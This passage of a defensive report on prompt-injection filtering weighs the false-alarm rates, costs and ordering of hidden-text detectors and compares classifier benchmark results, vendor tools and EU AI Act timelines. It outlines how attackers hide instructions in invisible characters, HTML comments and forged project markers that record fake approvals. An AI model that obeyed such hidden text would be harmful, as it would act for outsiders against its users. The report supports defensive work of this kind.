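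Language models narrowed it much further. Of the fast model's 34,448 flags, one in 800 was a known attack. When the stronger model labelled a post as an attack, it was still right only about once in 32 times. Nakibly and Babo report that 830 of the posts it wrongly labelled as attacks contained nothing aimed at AI, or were owners' tests of their own systems. Another 101 were markers that projects used to coordinate their own agents, whose commanding tone resembled an attack. So even after two models, a system that blocked automatically would mostly have blocked legitimate posts.

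The last row of the table can be applied to images by assuming that one in 100,000 is altered. That rate is invented, though close to the rates of AI-directed hidden text on GitHub and the web. At that rate, if a detector caught every altered image and flagged 2% of the others, only about one in 2,000 of its alarms would be correct. SAEgis, the detector in *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs*, performed about this well on its easier tests. Its precision there was usually 98% or more, but half of the images in those tests were altered.

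For half of its flags to be correct at this base rate, the detector would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000. Even if it raised no false alarms, a tester would need about 300,000 clean images to be 95% confident that the rate was that low, and the SAEgis tests used 100.

### What a wrong decision costs

Let p be the probability that a flagged input is harmful, L the loss from letting an attack through, and B the cost of blocking a harmless input. Blocking is worthwhile if pL is greater than (1 − p)B, or equivalently if:

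L / B > (1 − p) / p

To justify blocking images, an attack would have to do 2,000 times as much damage as a wrongly rejected upload. That may be true for a system that approves payments, but it is unlikely to be for one that captions holiday photographs. For the GitHub rule, the required ratio is 114,000 to 1.

B is much smaller for stripping because the system still processes the rest of the post or document. The rule also applies regardless of why someone hid the text. An agent can usually do without the editors' notes and software markers that make up most hidden text on GitHub. But stripping can damage Persian spelling and some emoji, and it can remove screen-reader-only labels that might have told an agent what a button with no visible label does. For each attack stopped, removing all HTML comments on GitHub would also have deleted 35 of the markers that projects use to coordinate their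 agents.

Nakibly and Babo recommend filtering hidden text by author instead of format, stripping what outsiders hide and keeping what the project's own members and bots hide. By their account of who posted the attacks, this would have removed 30 of the 43. The repository owner's account posted the other 13, and 11 of those were bait that one person set for other people's agents. Those agents' owners could still strip the bait if their filters treated the repository's owner as an outsider, so the filtering rule has to depend on whose agent is reading.

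An author filter does not work for a CV or a web page, where everything comes from an outsider. It also needs a reliable record of who wrote each part of the input, because anyone who can comment on a GitHub issue can type a marker that looks like a project's own. In the study, 47 of the markers recorded an approval or a skipped check, so an agent should check which account posted a marker before acting on it.

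Blocking suits signals that almost never appear in harmless inputs. In the study of CVs, all 100 checked CVs that both detection methods had flagged contained deliberately hidden text. A flag from both methods is therefore strong enough evidence to stop automatic processing, but an employer should still have a person review the CV before rejecting anyone, because 100 correct flags out of 100 are compatible with an error rate of up to 3%.

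False alarms also add up when an agent performs a task in many steps. If a single flag stops the task, and each of its k harmless inputs has an independent chance F of a false alarm, the share of tasks that fail is:

1 − (1 − F)ᵏ

With a 2% false positive rate and 20 inputs per task, a third of harmless tasks would fail. Liu's test used short tasks, with three or four tool outputs each, but ProtectAI v2's false alarms would still have stopped 69% of them. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) adds that interruptions make people trust the safeguard less, which may lead them to turn it off.

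Flagging avoids these failures only if the system lets flagged inputs through before anyone reviews them, which lets attacks through too. Flagging also requires enough reviewers. A service that receives a million images a day would get 20,000 flags from the detector in the table, about ten of them correct. At one minute per flag, reviewing them would take 42 people a full working day. The number of flags can still be informative when nobody reviews them individually, as when Microsoft's rule for tag characters revealed a spam campaign.

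### Running costs

Running these checks costs little compared with paying people to review the flags. Nakibly and Babo's search for hidden text ran at about 4,300 posts a second on a laptop, so it could search all 142.7 million posts in a little over nine hours. PhantomLint, which renders and reads suspicious passages, needed about 68 seconds per research paper. The vision model that compared CVs with their extracted text cost 1.3 cents per CV. At $20 an hour, a person who spends one minute on a flag costs 33 cents, about 25 times as much. With 2,000 false alarms for each altered image, finding one altered image would cost about $670 in wages.

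A slower second check can therefore be worth running because it removes false alarms. If two checks make unrelated mistakes, their R/F ratios multiply. Two image detectors that each improved the odds by a factor of 50 would together raise the odds of an attack from one in 100,000 to about one in 40. The gain disappears if both make mistakes on the same inputs. Recall can only fall, because an attack has to trigger both checks before the system acts.

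### Decode, clean, check

A check has to run on exactly what the model will receive, so the order of decoding, cleaning and checking matters.

Suppose that an email contains the word "invoice" with a zero-width space in the middle, and that the space is in escaped form, as a short code of ordinary characters. A search for "invoice" finds nothing. A cleaning rule finds no invisible character to remove either, because at this stage there is none. If the application then decodes the email, the model receives the invisible character. A safer sequence is:

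1. Decode the text in the same way as the application.
2. Remove the unwanted characters, and record what they were.
3. Search or classify the cleaned text.
4. Send that text to the model without further changes.

If the system searched the text before cleaning it, it could miss a split "invoice" that cleaning would later rejoin. Cleaning can also create new invisible characters, so AWS repeats the step in Java until the text stops changing. The record in step 2 preserves evidence, since forty invisible characters in a short email are suspicious even if the cleaned text is harmless.

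Rules that depend on a PDF's layout must run before text extraction, so Thienpreecha and Subramanian recommend inspecting the document as it arrives and using other safeguards afterwards.

Removing formatting before classification can reduce false positives, but it can also leave hidden text unchecked. Liu found that PIGuard, another classifier, flagged 24.6% of harmless GitHub README files with their markup and only 5.6% without it. Removing the markup is an easy improvement if the model also receives the stripped version. If the model still gets the original, it receives anything hidden in the discarded markup, such as an HTML comment, without the classifier having checked it.

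### Classifiers that read the text

As a second layer, a learned classifier can also screen for injections in visible text. Developers fine-tune a small language model on examples labelled as injections or harmless. The model scores each new text from 0 to 1, and the system typically flags anything above 0.5.

A perplexity filter scores how surprising a text is to a language model instead. If the model gives the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, each based on the tokens before it, then:

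perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / N]

A text in which every token had a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. A perplexity filter is suited to computer-generated attack strings that look like gibberish, but not to injections in fluent English, which are no more surprising than any other sentence. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) cites earlier tests of perplexity filters and other preprocessing in which no single method protected against all types of attack.

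Liu compared fifteen learned detectors on two sets of simulated agent tasks. AgentDojo covers office work, travel, banking and messaging, and τ-bench covers customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu got tool outputs that were certain to be harmless by running the tool calls that solve each task, with no model or attack involved. Liu then planted published attacks in the data, repeated the calls, and labeled an output as injected if it had changed. A third benchmark, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and programming answers with planted instructions.

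The table lists seven of the detectors, with false alarms measured at each detector's default threshold and recall measured at a threshold that flags 1% of the harmless inputs in the same test.

| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | Tasks stopped, AgentDojo | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | Recall, BIPIA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
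| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard is the best of the fifteen on BIPIA and nearly the worst on AgentDojo, where it gave the maximum score to a message saying only that a password had been updated. Its published training data includes 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, which explains much of this difference. Training on an attack's wording did not help by itself. PIGuard had trained on most of the attacks planted in τ-bench, though only as short prompts, and it caught 52% of those and 56% of the ones it had never seen. Horizon-Labs's training data contained none of the benchmarks' attacks but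 did include text laid out like tool outputs. The form of the training examples seems to matter more than the particular attacks in them.

False alarms were more predictable. A detector that often flagged harmless outputs on one agent benchmark usually did so on the other, so a defender can learn a lot from testing on harmless data alone. Horizon-Labs's detector raised no false alarms on 339 outputs, but this is weak evidence for a busy service because the true rate could still be almost 1%. On τ-bench, the same detector flagged 0.7% of harmless outputs.

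False alarms on security topics are harder to fix. Shire and Kim's best detector had an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data and flagged only 1.2% of harmless prompts there. But it flagged 31% of harmless prompts about security and AI instructions, which were taken from public collections. A higher threshold would not solve this, because the detector gave most of its mistakes high confidence scores.

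Shire and Kim then added 419 harmless security prompts to the training data. False alarms fell from 48% to 0.1% on similar prompts that the researchers had written themselves, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on public ones. Developers who tested only on prompts they had written themselves would have thought the problem was solved. A simple keyword rule caught only 3.5% of attacks and flagged 23% of the harmless security prompts, which would make it nearly useless to a company whose customers discuss security.

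All of these recall figures are for fixed attacks, and adaptive testing has lowered the detection rates of such defences.

### What vendors document

To block tag characters, AWS's Guardrails product uses a written definition of the forbidden content and five sample phrases. AWS's stripping code is a better choice because tag characters are a range of code points, which a program can test for exactly and a written definition specifies only loosely.

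Microsoft offers Prompt Shields, a filter for attacks in a user's prompt and in documents, emails or websites. It now includes Spotlighting, which transforms outside content to mark its origin for the model. Microsoft reports that Spotlighting reduced the success rate of indirect injections from over 50% to below 2% in experiments with GPT models. Unlike a detector, Spotlighting does not classify documents as malicious or safe, so it raises no false alarms.

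According to Microsoft's documentation, Spotlighting is off by default. There is no direct charge for it, but it rewrites documents in base-64, which uses more tokens and can push a large document over the model's size limit. The model also occasionally mentions the encoding in its answer. A search for invisible characters has to run before the encoding, because they are no longer recognisable in the encoded text, even though the model can still decode them.

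Meta releases its Prompt Guard detectors for others to run, so Liu could test them. Liu did not test Prompt Shields because the comparison left out detectors that companies offer only through an online interface. OpenAI's and Anthropic's guides to file inputs explain which form of a document reaches the model, which helps customers put a check in the right place.

### Standards and law

The 2025 guidance from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a security non-profit, covers direct and indirect prompt injection. It recommends filtering inputs and outputs, giving the application as few permissions as possible, and requiring human approval for risky actions. NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning describes attacks and possible defences, and suggests designing applications on the assumption that injection can succeed wherever a model reads untrusted material. Both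 documents are voluntary, and neither sets a recall or false positive rate that a filter must reach.

The EU AI Act is binding, but its main requirement in this area does not apply yet. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model err. The Act lists adversarial examples as such inputs, and hidden instructions seem to fit the description too. It does not specify a method, so a provider might comply by stripping hidden text instead of detecting attacks.

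These obligations were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to National Law Review, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. These systems include AI used in employment, such as a service that ranks CVs. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the delay covers most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III, which contains Article 15. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

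Data Protection Report (2026) notes that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards explaining how providers can comply. If those standards require detection rates, they will also need to require false positive rates on realistic traffic, because a detector that flagged every input would have a perfect detection rate.
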